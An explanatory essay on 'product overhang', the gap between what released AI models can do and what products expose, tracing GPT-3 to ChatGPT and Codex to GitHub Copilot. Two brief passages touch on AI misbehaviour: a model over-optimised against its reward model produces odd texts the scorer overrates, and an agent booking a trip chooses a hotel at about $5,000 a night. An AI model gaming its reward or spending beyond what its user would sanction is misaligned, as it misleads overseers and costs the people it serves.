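# Product overhang: what existing AI models can do before products let people use it

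## What a product overhang is, and two other gaps it is confused with

A product overhang is the gap between what a released AI model can already do and what available products let people do with it. Boris Cherny, who created the programming tool Claude Code at the AI company Anthropic, explained the term to the journalist Casey Newton in a 2026 Platformer interview, *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*. He said a model can be entirely capable of doing something even though "no one has built the product that lets the model do it". Cherny was describing his early days at Anthropic, which he joined in September 2024, but he told Newton he still feels the same way.

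If he is right, the visible effects of AI at any moment understate what existing models could do, and some future changes will only need someone to write the right program, not a new model. People often get this factual claim wrong, partly because they use nearly the same words for two other gaps. One is between what a model can do and what anyone has yet worked out how to make it do. The other is between what products offer and what people actually use.

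### Models and what surrounds them

A model on its own is a fixed set of numbers, called weights, produced by training. It takes in and produces text in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Companies that charge for access usually quote a price per million tokens. Ordinary use does not change the weights, which stay the same until the model's maker trains it again.

Few people use a model in that state. Most use a product, which has an interface, some tools, default settings, a price, and safeguards that block certain requests (so part of the gap may be deliberate). In *Building AI products*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans describes two ways to make one. A company can add buttons and menus that shape the prompt (the instructions the model receives), as the advertising group WPP did with an internal dashboard that lets staff steer models towards a particular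 brand's tone of voice. Or the company can build the model into other software, where the user never sees a prompt and may not know that the software contains AI.

Developers can also use many models through an API, an interface that lets their programs send text to a model and receive its replies. An API is not a product for most people, because its users still have to write the rest of the software. A product overhang can therefore persist even when anyone with an account can technically access the model.

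Much of what the developer has to write is the harness (also called a scaffold), the software that gives a model instructions, tools, memory and a working loop. A language model by itself can only emit text. If it needs to add up a column of figures, it writes a request for a calculator in a format that the harness recognises. The harness runs the calculator, appends the answer to the text so far and sends it all back to the model, which continues from there. After fifty such rounds, with a file system and a web browser as well as the calculator, the model may finish a job that it could not finish in a single reply, without any change to its weights. A model that works in such a loop, taking many steps towards a goal and reading the result of each, is called an agent.

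### From invention to diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) divides the process by which a new model comes to affect society into stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, that extend what AI can do. Innovation is the development of products and applications that consumers and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology. Diffusion is the broader social process through which adoption grows, and if the technology is disruptive enough, it may require firms to reorganise and laws and norms to change. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal that covers legal scholarship, applies three of these terms to law. The next version of a language model is an invention, a better legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

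Each stage needs different evidence. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan pairs methods with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and products with uplift studies, which measure how much a tool helps its users. He lists surveys for early adoption and economic indicators for the later adaptation of organisations and institutions. A high benchmark score is thus poor evidence that a useful product exists, and one of his slides is headed "Big gap between models and products".

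A product overhang lies in that gap between invention and innovation. A later gap may appear when people have a product but make little use of it. Narayanan and Kapoor stress this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) with the maxim "deployment is not diffusion". A company can put a new ability in front of hundreds of millions of people almost overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what.

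Narayanan and Kapoor describe innovation and diffusion as a feedback loop, so the stages do not run in strict order. Their chain also lacks a separate stage for finding out what a model can do once it exists. This omission matters more for language models than for most inventions, because even a model's makers may not know everything it can do when they release it.

### One phrase, several gaps

In March 2023, the week OpenAI announced GPT-4, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote in his newsletter Import AI that the model had a "capability overhang", as GPT-3 had before it. He meant that neither OpenAI nor the companies deploying GPT-4 had any idea how far its abilities extended, and that people would discover them collectively over the coming months and years. He added that nobody therefore knew the full range of plausible misuses either. Clark was describing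 an elicitation overhang, which consists of abilities that a model has but that nobody has yet found how to draw out, whether by prompting, tools or light further training. He also called the applications of GPT-4 shown so far "the comparatively dumb ones", which comes close to Cherny's complaint. But Clark thought the reason was that people didn't yet know what the model could do, while Cherny thinks too little has been built on it.

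OpenAI took up the same phrase nearly three years later. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) uses it for the gap between what AI tools can do and what a typical person does with them. This is an adoption overhang, because the abilities are already known and OpenAI already sells them. To estimate the gap, OpenAI compared heavy users of ChatGPT with typical users on the same paid plan. It conceded that this is an imperfect proxy, because the comparison does not measure the most the tools can do.

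Which of these meanings applies determines who has work to do. OpenAI's remedies include school programmes, skills certificates and partnerships with governments, which make sense if the products are good and the public hasn't yet learned to make full use of them. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in customers using more of what it sells. In Cherny's account, the work falls to people who build software. Neither remedy does much for the abilities Clark had in mind until somebody discovers them.

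"Capability overhang", then, is an umbrella term, and a reader who meets it has to work out which gap the writer means. Three yes-or-no facts are enough to decide:

| Gap | Has anyone got the model to do it? | Does a product offer it? | Do people commonly use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation overhang | No | No | No |
| Product overhang | Yes | No | No |
| Adoption overhang | Yes | Yes | No |

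A hardware or compute overhang, by contrast, is a surplus of computing power that would let whoever holds a newly trained model run a large number of copies at once. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog notes that this use of "overhang" has become less common.

The phrase "product overhang" appears to be recent. Cherny used it in a Y Combinator podcast in February 2026, recalling an "insane feeling of product overhang" from the days before Claude Code (Versolexis has a transcript). His conversation with Newton also took place before June. Envisioning's *Product Overhang* (2026), a glossary entry that the research firm added on 31 July, therefore places the term too late when it ties Cherny's use to the launch of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 that month. Whether Cherny coined the term is unclear, but the idea was around earlier under plainer names, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's "gap between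 models and products" in 2025.

### The fixed-weights test

A particular case was an overhang if a change of prompt, harness, interface, price or user habit would alone have released the ability, with the model's weights exactly as they were when it came out. Otherwise, the ability came from later training and was ordinary progress in models. We can usually identify the kind of overhang from the change that was needed. If it was a prompting trick or a new sort of harness that nobody had thought of, the gap was in elicitation. If it was a new interface, or a harness that put known tricks into a form people could buy, the gap was in the product. If users only had to change what they did with software they already had, the gap was in adoption.

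Light further training is hard to classify because it changes the model's weights slightly. Clark's newsletter of March 2023 includes an example. Researchers at Stanford took LLaMA, a Facebook model whose weights had leaked, and trained it further on example answers that they had generated with an OpenAI model. The project cost about $600, including $100 for the training itself. In a blind comparison, the resulting model, Alpaca, won 90 times and the OpenAI model 89 times. It is unclear whether the training taught LLaMA to answer like that or uncovered an ability it already had. Clark suspected that Alpaca benefited from imitating a far more expensive model, which sounds at least partly like teaching. Strictly, a case like this fails the test. It may still be evidence of an elicitation overhang if the training was too light to have created the ability from nothing, but it is weak evidence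 that only a product was missing.

The test is often invalid because the model changed at the same time as the product, or because the ability was unreliable or cost too much to use.

A change of model is the hardest gap to tell apart from a product overhang, because good product builders plan for better models. In the February podcast, Cherny advises founders to build for the model that will exist in six months, not for today's. When work on such a product begins, there may be no overhang. The product starts to work when the next model arrives, and from outside this looks just like a clever product making an existing ability usable. Product improvements can also be mistaken for model improvements. Cherny estimates that a better harness can improve performance by perhaps 10–20%, depending on the domain, and that the next model then essentially wipes out the gain. Comparing only the old product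 on the old model with the new product on the new one doesn't show how much the product and the model each contributed.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "capability-reliability gap", which they consider a major barrier to building useful agents. A model that can sometimes do a task may still be useless to anyone who needs it done consistently. Cherny gave Newton an example in a story he meant as praise. He had Cowork, another of Anthropic's agent products, book a trip, and over a couple of hours it booked eight flights and five hotels. One of the hotels cost about $5,000 a night. Cherny was checking the bookings, so he noticed and could easily have it rebooked.

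Cost is unusual because price is also part of the test. If a model becomes cheaper to run while its weights stay the same, and people then start using it for something new, the lower price did release the ability. But nobody had overlooked anything before the price fell. A firm that had built the product then would have lost money on every customer, so it would be misleading to say that only a designer was missing.

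Suppose that in January a company releases a model behind a chat window that accepts a page or two of pasted text. In June another firm releases a program for bookkeepers that gives a model a client's invoices and bank statements, a calculator, and an instruction to list every payment that does not match. Many bookkeepers buy it. Was there a product overhang from January to June?

We first check whether the improvement came from new weights. Suppose the June program runs on a version of the model that its maker retrained in April. We run the January version in the June program and count the payments it handles correctly. If it gets 97 in 100 right, against 98 for the April version, nearly all of the improvement came from the program. If it gets only 60, the improvement came from April's training, and there was little or no overhang.

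Suppose the January model matched 97% of payments correctly. A client with a hundred payments a month needs all of them right, and if errors are independent, the chance of a month without one is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. The model was therefore not good enough for a service that files accounts without anyone checking them, and no interface would have changed that. It was good enough for a bookkeeper who checks the list and finds checking quicker than matching by hand.

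Cost can also keep an ability out of use. A year of one client's papers might run to 150,000 words, or 200,000 tokens, and an agent that rereads them at each of fifty steps takes in 10 million tokens. At $3 per million tokens, that comes to $30 a client, which is no obstacle. At $60 per million, it comes to $600, quite possibly more than the bookkeeper charges for the job. If that was the price in January, then a price cut made the ability usable.

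If the price was low all along, the January model could have done the work for a bookkeeper who checked it, but no product offered it. Even then, the five months count as a product overhang only if somebody already knew how to get the model to do the matching. If the matching works only when the prompt tells the model to write out each subtraction, and nobody tried that until May, then most of the wait was an elicitation overhang and only the last few weeks were a product overhang. If the January chat window already accepted whole files and had a calculator, but bookkeepers never thought to upload any files, the gap was one of adoption, and the June program succeeded by getting them to use what they already had.

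## From GPT-3 to ChatGPT: what happened in the thirty months between

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks other people could have built ChatGPT. According to *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he said in January 2023 that OpenAI had offered ChatGPT's model through its API for about ten months before making the chatbot. He had expected another company to build a product around dialogue, and OpenAI had urged developers to do it, but "people wouldn't quite do it".

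OpenAI changed the model several times in the thirty months between the publication of GPT-3 and the launch of ChatGPT. This complicates the account of ChatGPT as a plain case of product overhang, in which the missing piece was a chat window.

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. The API opened in June to approved customers only. OpenAI said it would review every application before it went live and would consider, among other things, how open-ended the application was. In January 2021 it added its first models tuned to follow instructions to the API, in beta. It ended the waitlist on 18 November 2021, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start at once, although it still reviewed what they built (OpenAI, 2021). An improved version of the instruction-following models, InstructGPT, became the API's default on 27 January 2022.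 At about the same time, OpenAI finished training a model in a new series, GPT-3.5. It tuned that model to make ChatGPT, which it released on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview".

### Why raw GPT-3 was hard to use

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next token in a very large collection of internet text. A model with only that training continues a request as it would any other text. In an example from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the prompt asks GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. This was a sensible continuation, since such a line on a web page might well be the first in a list of exercises, but it didn't answer the request. Jan Leike, then head of OpenAI's alignment team, said in Axios' *An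 AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage".

Users could work around this with few-shot prompting. They typed two or three questions with their answers, added a new question, and stopped just after the word "Answer", so that the most likely continuation was an answer. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the work on ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that these early models "basically do autocomplete", so people had to set up a very good prompt with examples. GPT-3 could answer questions from the day it came out, but every user had to learn how to get it to do so.

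Developers soon saw that software could also write the prompt for the user. By March 2021, nine months after the API opened, more than 300 applications used GPT-3, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. Two of the best known suited a model that continues text. In AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, the player types an action and the model writes what happens next. The game started on GPT-2, and paying players had a GPT-3 version from the middle of 2020. Jasper, which launched in 2021, sold marketing copy. Customers entered a product's name and a tone of voice in a form, and the software inserted these into a prepared prompt.

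Neither company needed OpenAI to retrain anything. The product overhang for fiction and advertising copy therefore lasted between a few weeks and a year. Mistakes also mattered little in these uses, since a false statement in a fantasy story does no harm and a copywriter reads a draft before using it. AI Dungeon's players took turns with the model more than two years before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT did not introduce turn-taking in 2022.

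### Training a model to follow requests

A general assistant has to respond sensibly to requests that no developer has written a prompt for. OpenAI's solution was to train the model further. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this training in three steps.

The first step was instruction tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from API customers and some from the contractors themselves. OpenAI then adjusted GPT-3's weights to make those answers more probable. The beta models of January 2021 had only this kind of training.

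In the second step, contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate reward model, which scores an answer to a given prompt. If one answer scores *d* points higher than another, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is about 73% for a one-point lead and 88% for a two-point lead. The reward model can then score any number of new answers without a person reading them.

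The third step is reinforcement learning. The second and third steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this. If this training goes too far, the model learns to write odd texts that the reward model overrates, so OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the model drifted from its state after the first step. It also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because the tuned models otherwise got worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French.

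Given the prompt about the moon landing, InstructGPT replied that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back so that everyone could see them.

Ouyang and colleagues then had contractors compare answers from different models, using prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. That prompt came from a small competition in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions.

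These percentages give a rough estimate of how much of the improvement could come from a prompt alone. By the reward model's formula, winning 85% of comparisons corresponds to a lead of about 1.7 points over plain GPT-3, and winning 71% corresponds to a lead of about 0.9 points over GPT-3 with the prompt. On that scale, two people working for an hour each achieved about half of the improvement without changing the weights. A company could have put their prompt into a product in 2020.

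The rest of the improvement took training. OpenAI argued that even this part "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had, because the tuning used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training and so could teach the model little that was new. That is plausible for knowledge. The small model's win doesn't suggest that it knew as much as the large one, only that contractors found its answers more useful for the sort of thing customers asked, nearly half of which was writing text of one kind or another. (A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often, so the result wasn't just the first group's taste.)

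OpenAI's argument is weaker for reliability. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. GPT-3 could evidently produce a faithful summary, since it often did. But InstructGPT was a better tool because it made things up about half as often, and it isn't obvious that any interface could have reduced GPT-3's rate as much.

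### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Will Douglas Heaven interviewed four of ChatGPT's makers about three months after its launch. Leike told him that ChatGPT was "not a fundamentally more capable model" than what OpenAI had before, and that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Schulman said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw ability, but that ChatGPT was more accessible and easier to use.

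These first-hand accounts support Altman's. Still, the models changed more than "the same basic models" suggests. Ouyang and colleagues made their InstructGPT models from GPT-3, whereas ChatGPT came from GPT-3.5, a series that OpenAI trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021 (AIwire, 2022). Schulman told Patel that the new model was good at both language and code, and that his team soon noticed how well it helped with programming. New training on that scale is ordinary progress in models. OpenAI's launch post (2022) says this training ended in early 2022, so customers may have had a tuned GPT-3.5 model for about eight to ten months before ChatGPT, which fits Altman's figure better than Leike's.

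OpenAI then trained the model again for conversation. Its trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted to dialogue, and repeated the ranking and reinforcement learning. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the team, told Heaven that the conversational data had "a big positive impact".

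Schulman told Patel that the chat format helped because it made the task clearer, both for the model and for the people writing its training examples. "Complete this text, but in a nice or helpful way" is vague, whereas most people already have some idea of how a helpful robot should talk. The examples were therefore more consistent, and so was the model's behaviour, including its admissions of what it could not do. Since this apparent product decision also improved the model itself, it is hard to separate the product's share of the credit from the model's.

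Other changes needed no training. The chat software sent the earlier turns of a conversation back to the model with each new message, so a user who got a poor answer could say what was wrong instead of rewriting the prompt. ChatGPT was free during the preview. Users had no settings to understand and didn't have to describe an application to OpenAI and wait for approval.

The closest thing to ChatGPT before its release was the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out the models on the API. From November 2021, anyone in a supported country could open an account, type a question and get an answer from an instruction-tuned model. Some people used it for conversation. Contractors classed 8.4% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected, mostly from the Playground, as chat. In a later post quoted by Fast Company Middle East, Altman wrote that OpenAI got the idea for a demo from watching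 developers enjoy talking to the model there. Those developers could already use the model's conversational ability, but OpenAI presented the Playground as a place to prototype software, and few other people had a reason to look for it. *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (Thompson, 2022) puts GPT-3's subscribed users at one million within two years, a number that ChatGPT reached in five days.

Patel asked Schulman whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public tools. "Not exactly", he said. Someone who was able to fine-tune GPT-3.5 could have come close, but only after several rounds of having people correct the model's own outputs. He said that putting a chat wrapper on an instruction-following model OpenAI had released shortly before ChatGPT would also have got "decently close", although that model was less accurate about facts and about its own limits. This is probably the best available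 estimate of what the interface alone could have done, and Schulman had no obvious reason to play down his own team's training work.

### Why nobody else built it

Altman was puzzled that developers ignored the opportunity. They did so partly because OpenAI restricted it. *Is it allowed if I use the API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, answers no to a question about building an open-ended conversational AI, because people might become attached to the chatbot, misuse it or turn to it for medical or legal advice. Another thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, lists other dangers behind OpenAI's rules, such as a system that encourages self-harm or persuades users of racist beliefs.

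The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* shows how late the company relaxed its controls. Developers needed OpenAI's approval for their applications until 25 October 2022, and had to register them until 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT's release. It is less clear exactly when OpenAI dropped its objection to open-ended chatbots. But a start-up planning a general assistant in the spring of 2022 would have needed permission from OpenAI, which thought such products too risky. It would also have paid OpenAI for every token, at prices that were not cut until September, so a free version would have been expensive to run.

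Altman may still be right that OpenAI encouraged products based on dialogue, since its guidelines evidently allowed some chatbots, and a bot that answers questions about one company's deliveries is a dialogue product too. But ChatGPT appealed to people because they could ask it almost anything, and OpenAI's reviewers were watching for that feature. To that extent, the gap was a deliberate safeguard and is little evidence that developers lacked imagination.

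OpenAI's rules did not bind companies with models of their own. In August 2022 Meta put BlenderBot 3 on the web, with a free chat window for users in the United States. Its model had 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3. BlenderBot flopped, according to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. Its failure suggests that a chat window alone was not enough. Meta had trained BlenderBot mainly to hold a conversation, while OpenAI trained ChatGPT to carry out requests as well. But the two also differed in their underlying models and in who could use them, so the comparison doesn't show how much the difference in training mattered.

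In November 2022, Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, after three days. Critics objected that it produced fluent but false scientific text. ChatGPT had a similar fault, and OpenAI admitted in the launch post that it sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". ChatGPT may have fared better partly because OpenAI offered it as a chatbot for people to try out, whereas Meta had offered Galactica as a tool for scientists.

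Google had the longest potential head start. It announced its conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but gave the public no access until limited demonstrations began in 2022. If LaMDA could have done most of what ChatGPT later did, Google had a product overhang for up to eighteen months. Schulman doubted that it could. He told Patel that, judging by the examples in Google's papers, LaMDA and its predecessor Meena were very good at chat but suited to amusements such as playing a character, and "not so functional" for a job like reworking his code. This is weak evidence, since he was assessing a competitor's model from published examples, but there is little better because LaMDA was not open to the public at the time.

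OpenAI's staff did not see much of an overhang either. Schulman told Kara Manke, of the University of California, Berkeley, that 30 or 40 friends and relatives of staff had tested the chatbot and "basically liked it", but that none raved. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published in September 2026, Brockman recalled that OpenAI had to pay about 200 testers to use it. According to a report that Willison (2023) quotes, some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

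Brockman's explanation is that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, and once staff had used it, they saw only the flaws in GPT-3.5 and couldn't imagine anybody wanting it. He saw the ChatGPT launch mainly as a way to prepare the servers for GPT-4. Product overhangs in general may last partly because the people best placed to notice what a released model could do are often already working with its successor, which makes the released one look poor to them.

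### Dividing up the thirty months

The model that OpenAI turned into ChatGPT did not exist for about the first twenty-one months. OpenAI could have put a chat window on GPT-3 in 2020, or on the first instruction-tuned models in January 2021, and some people would surely have used it, but it would have been a worse assistant and made things up more often. Most of this period therefore counts as further training. There was also an elicitation overhang, because a good prompt could provide about half of InstructGPT's advantage and the rest took only light tuning. OpenAI had helped develop RLHF years earlier, so it wasn't waiting for a new method.

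That leaves about nine months of 2022 in which a tuned GPT-3.5 model may have been available but no general chat product used it. OpenAI spent much of that time on dialogue training, which did improve the model. Schulman's "decently close" refers to a model released only shortly before ChatGPT, so the one from early 2022 might have been further from ChatGPT in quality. People could test this by comparing the earlier model with ChatGPT in the same chat interface, but OpenAI withdrew its GPT-3.5 instruction models from the API in January 2024, so outsiders can no longer run it. The available evidence suggests that the product overhang lasted at most nine of the thirty months, that it involved a chatbot somewhat worse than ChatGPT, and that OpenAI's own rules helped prolong it for most of that time.

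## From GPT-3's code demonstrations to GitHub Copilot

In July 2020, while OpenAI was still giving people access to its API a few at a time, Sharif Shameem posted on Twitter a program that built web pages from descriptions. He asked for the Google logo, a search box and two light grey buttons, and GPT-3 wrote the code for a copy of Google's home page. Shameem ran a start-up called Debuild and wanted people with no technical training to be able to make web applications this way, according to Business Insider.

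Shameem used few-shot prompting. In posts that AIhub reprinted, he explained that he had only had to give GPT-3 two samples. It then handled most other requests, although the code for tables sometimes exceeded the 512-token limit. Jordan Singer, a designer at the payments company Square, built more software around the model. In his post *This changes everything* (2020), he explained that GPT-3 wrote a simplified description of an app's screen, which his program turned into commands for the design tool Figma. The program also arranged the layout and fetched photographs and icons. The results were sometimes flawed but usually needed only a tweak or two, according to The New York Times' *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020).

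OpenAI had not built GPT-3 to write code. Dario Amodei, who was then its vice-president for research and later co-founded Anthropic, said at a conference in February 2023 that OpenAI discovered during training that the model could write Python, and learned only after release, from a user's tweet, that it could also make websites in JavaScript. The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, which reports his remarks, doesn't name the user, but Shameem's posts fit the description. Amodei concluded that to discover some of what a model can do, a company has to "deploy it to a million people".

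By the fixed-weights test, this was an elicitation overhang that lasted a few weeks. GPT-3 already had the ability when the API opened in June, and users brought it out with a prompt in July. But the posts don't show how often GPT-3 failed, and people tend to share the attempts that work.

### How OpenAI measured coding ability

OpenAI was already working on models for code when Shameem posted his demonstration. In May 2020, it had collected Python code from public projects on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, a group of GPT models that OpenAI trained further on 159 gigabytes of this code.

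OpenAI researchers tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already holds solutions to many published exercises, which the model might have memorised. Each problem gives the start of a function (a small reusable piece of a program) and a plain-English description of what it should do. One asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions in a list. The model writes the rest of the function, and a computer runs it through a set of tests, about eight on average. An answer counts as correct only if it passes them all.

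Because a language model picks each token partly at random, it can fail a problem once and solve it on the next try. Chen and colleagues therefore reported a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. They generated *n* = 200 attempts at each problem, counted the number *c* that passed, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn from the 200 all fail. They then averaged the result over all the problems.

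Codex had about a 17% chance of solving the problem about odd numbers in one attempt (pass@1), equivalent to 34 correct attempts in 200. For that problem, pass@10 is about 85% and pass@100 is practically 100%. On a harder problem, decoding a scrambled text, it succeeded about once in 200 attempts. Pass@100 is still 50% there, because 100 attempts drawn from the 200 have an even chance of including the correct one.

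The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and about 70% with a hundred. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-3 solved 0% with one attempt each. But the GPT models in this comparison had at most 12 billion parameters, while the largest on the API had 175 billion, so the result doesn't mean that Shameem's demonstrations were a fluke.

GitHub's own early tests suggest that the larger model had some real ability. In engineers' recollections published by GitHub (2023), Albert Ziegler says that someone used to propose a code generator every six months or so, and the answer was always that current models couldn't do it. When OpenAI gave his team access to the API in 2020, the model solved about half of the small problems they set it. This isn't a clean test of GPT-3 either, because the model may already have had extra training on code.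 Thomas Dohmke, who later became GitHub's chief executive, remembers it as an early preview of Codex, according to AI Engineer.

Two other results suggest that this training added ability rather than only uncovering what was already there. GPT-J, a model with half as many parameters as the largest GPT model in the comparison, solved more than 11% of the problems with one attempt, and 8% of the text in its training collection was code from GitHub. Chen and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that starting from a GPT model made Codex's training faster but gave it no higher score than training from scratch on the code. With InstructGPT, OpenAI could argue that a little tuning had unlocked abilities GPT-3 already had. That argument is hard to make for Codex, given this result and its training on 100 billion tokens of code.

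The score for a hundred attempts overstates what a product could offer in 2021, because the correct attempt has to be picked out and a programmer halfway through a new function seldom has tests ready to do it. Chen and colleagues measured the difference on a version of Codex with some additional training. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and 77.5% when they used the tests to choose among a hundred. When they instead chose the attempt whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average, it solved 44.5%. Most of the extra ability was unavailable without a way to check the answers, which coding agents later got by running tests themselves.

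### A product that was waiting for a model

The July demonstrations were therefore only partly a product overhang. GPT-3 as released could support a tool like Singer's, whose user can immediately see whether a screen looks right and adjust it, but a tool that professional programmers would keep switched on all day needed a model with more training on code.

Such a tool already existed, but with a weaker model. *Fun with GPT-3* (2020) describes a developer who had been using TabNine, which completes lines of code, for about a year. It ran on GPT-2, and he was eager for a version with GPT-3. Chen and colleagues tested TabNine's largest free model, which solved 2.6% of HumanEval problems with one attempt, about a tenth of Codex's score. Here the product came before the stronger model, which is the opposite of an overhang.

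### From a chatbot to grey text

Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive until 2021, told Patel that GPT-3 "really blew my mind" and that he wanted to build something with it but didn't know what. His first idea, before code completion, was a chatbot that would answer programmers' questions. It gave wonderful demonstrations, but in use about a quarter of its answers were excellent and the rest were useless.

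The team then moved the model into the code editor and had it write whole functions, but that was not satisfying either. Short completions in a drop-down menu worked better, but the menu had no room for longer code. For that, the programmer had to press a key, wait, and choose among several versions of the same function. GitHub hoped to use these choices to improve the model, but reading three versions took more effort than reading one, and often none of them was any good.

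In the design GitHub kept, a suggestion appears in grey at the cursor while the programmer types, as Gmail already did for email. The programmer can accept it or keep typing. The software uses the cursor's position to determine whether the programmer is starting a block of code. If so, it requests the whole block from the model; otherwise, it requests the rest of the line. Friedman said the model had to be small enough to respond quickly and large enough to be accurate. All this took four or five months. More than 60% of the GitHub engineers who installed the tool were still using it 30 days later, which impressed Friedman because such an intrusive product is easy to resent and turn off.

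This design suits an unreliable model because people can check each suggestion quickly. If a suggestion is useful with probability *p*, a useful one saves *g* seconds, and dealing with any suggestion takes *c* seconds, the tool saves time on average when *p* × *g* is greater than *c*. Suppose *p* is 25% for both a chatbot and grey-text suggestions. If asking the chatbot a question and trying out its answer takes a minute, and a good answer saves three minutes, each question saves 45 seconds on average but takes 60, a net loss of 15 seconds. If glancing at grey text takes two seconds and a good suggestion saves 12, each suggestion saves three seconds on average and takes two, a net gain of one second.

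Copilot's acceptance rate suggests that something like this happened. When it went on general sale in 2022, programmers accepted 26% of its suggestions, according to ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness*. That is very close to the success rate at which the chatbot had failed, although the two figures measure different things and come from different models. GitHub (2023) later made the idea a rule for its AI products: users should be able to spot wrong suggestions easily and deal with them with little effort.

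Short suggestions probably also limited Codex to tasks it could do. When Chen and colleagues gave it descriptions that chained together simple operations, such as converting text to lowercase and then removing every third character, each additional operation cut its success rate by a factor of two to three. The arithmetic above also leaves out the harm done when a programmer accepts a wrong suggestion. Chen and colleagues warned that code from Codex could look correct without doing what the user intended, and that novices were especially at risk.

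GitHub also improved the results without new model weights by changing what it sent to the model. Early versions sometimes suggested Python at the top of a file in another language, so the team added a line naming the language. About a month later, they found that the file's path and name worked better, because a name like "connectiondatabase.py" indicates both the language and the likely purpose. Ziegler then wrote a component that searched the programmer's other open files for similar passages and added them to the prompt. His colleagues remember a large rise in the share of suggestions that users accepted, though they give no figures.

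But the models were improving too. OpenAI first supplied a model for Python only, then one for JavaScript and one for many languages. Johan Rosenkilde, a researcher at GitHub, remembers that users barely noticed most of the updates, but that the third version of Codex made an obvious difference, especially in less common languages. So Friedman's account doesn't show how much of the success came from the grey text. The later history of chatbots suggests that the model mattered a great deal. A question-and-answer tool for programmers failed in 2020, but two years later ChatGPT, which had a better model and was good at answering programmers' questions, succeeded.

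GitHub had a capable team with early access, but it still needed months of design work to find an interface that now seems "trivially obvious" to Friedman. Those months don't strictly count as a product overhang, because OpenAI had not yet released Codex and no other company could have built on it.

### Launch and the first trial

GitHub (2021) launched Copilot as a technical preview on 29 June 2021, a little over eleven months after Shameem's and Singer's posts. It ran on what Chen and colleagues call a "distinct production version" of Codex, so the scores they report are not exactly Copilot's. GitHub (2022) opened it to all individual developers on 21 June 2022 for $10 a month or $100 a year, which reportedly did not cover the cost of running it. By then 1.2 million developers had used the preview. According to Thurrott's *GitHub Copilot is Now Generally Available*, GitHub claimed that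 in files where Copilot was switched on, it was writing nearly 40% of the code in popular languages such as Python. Copilot could write that much even if developers rejected three in four of its suggestions, because it offers them continually.

In the five weeks before Copilot's general release, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues ran what they believed was the first controlled experiment on an AI coding tool with professional programmers, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). They hired 95 freelancers through Upwork and randomly assigned 45 of them to use Copilot. Everyone had to write a simple JavaScript web server that passed twelve tests, and faster work earned more, from $20 up to $160. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes the others took.

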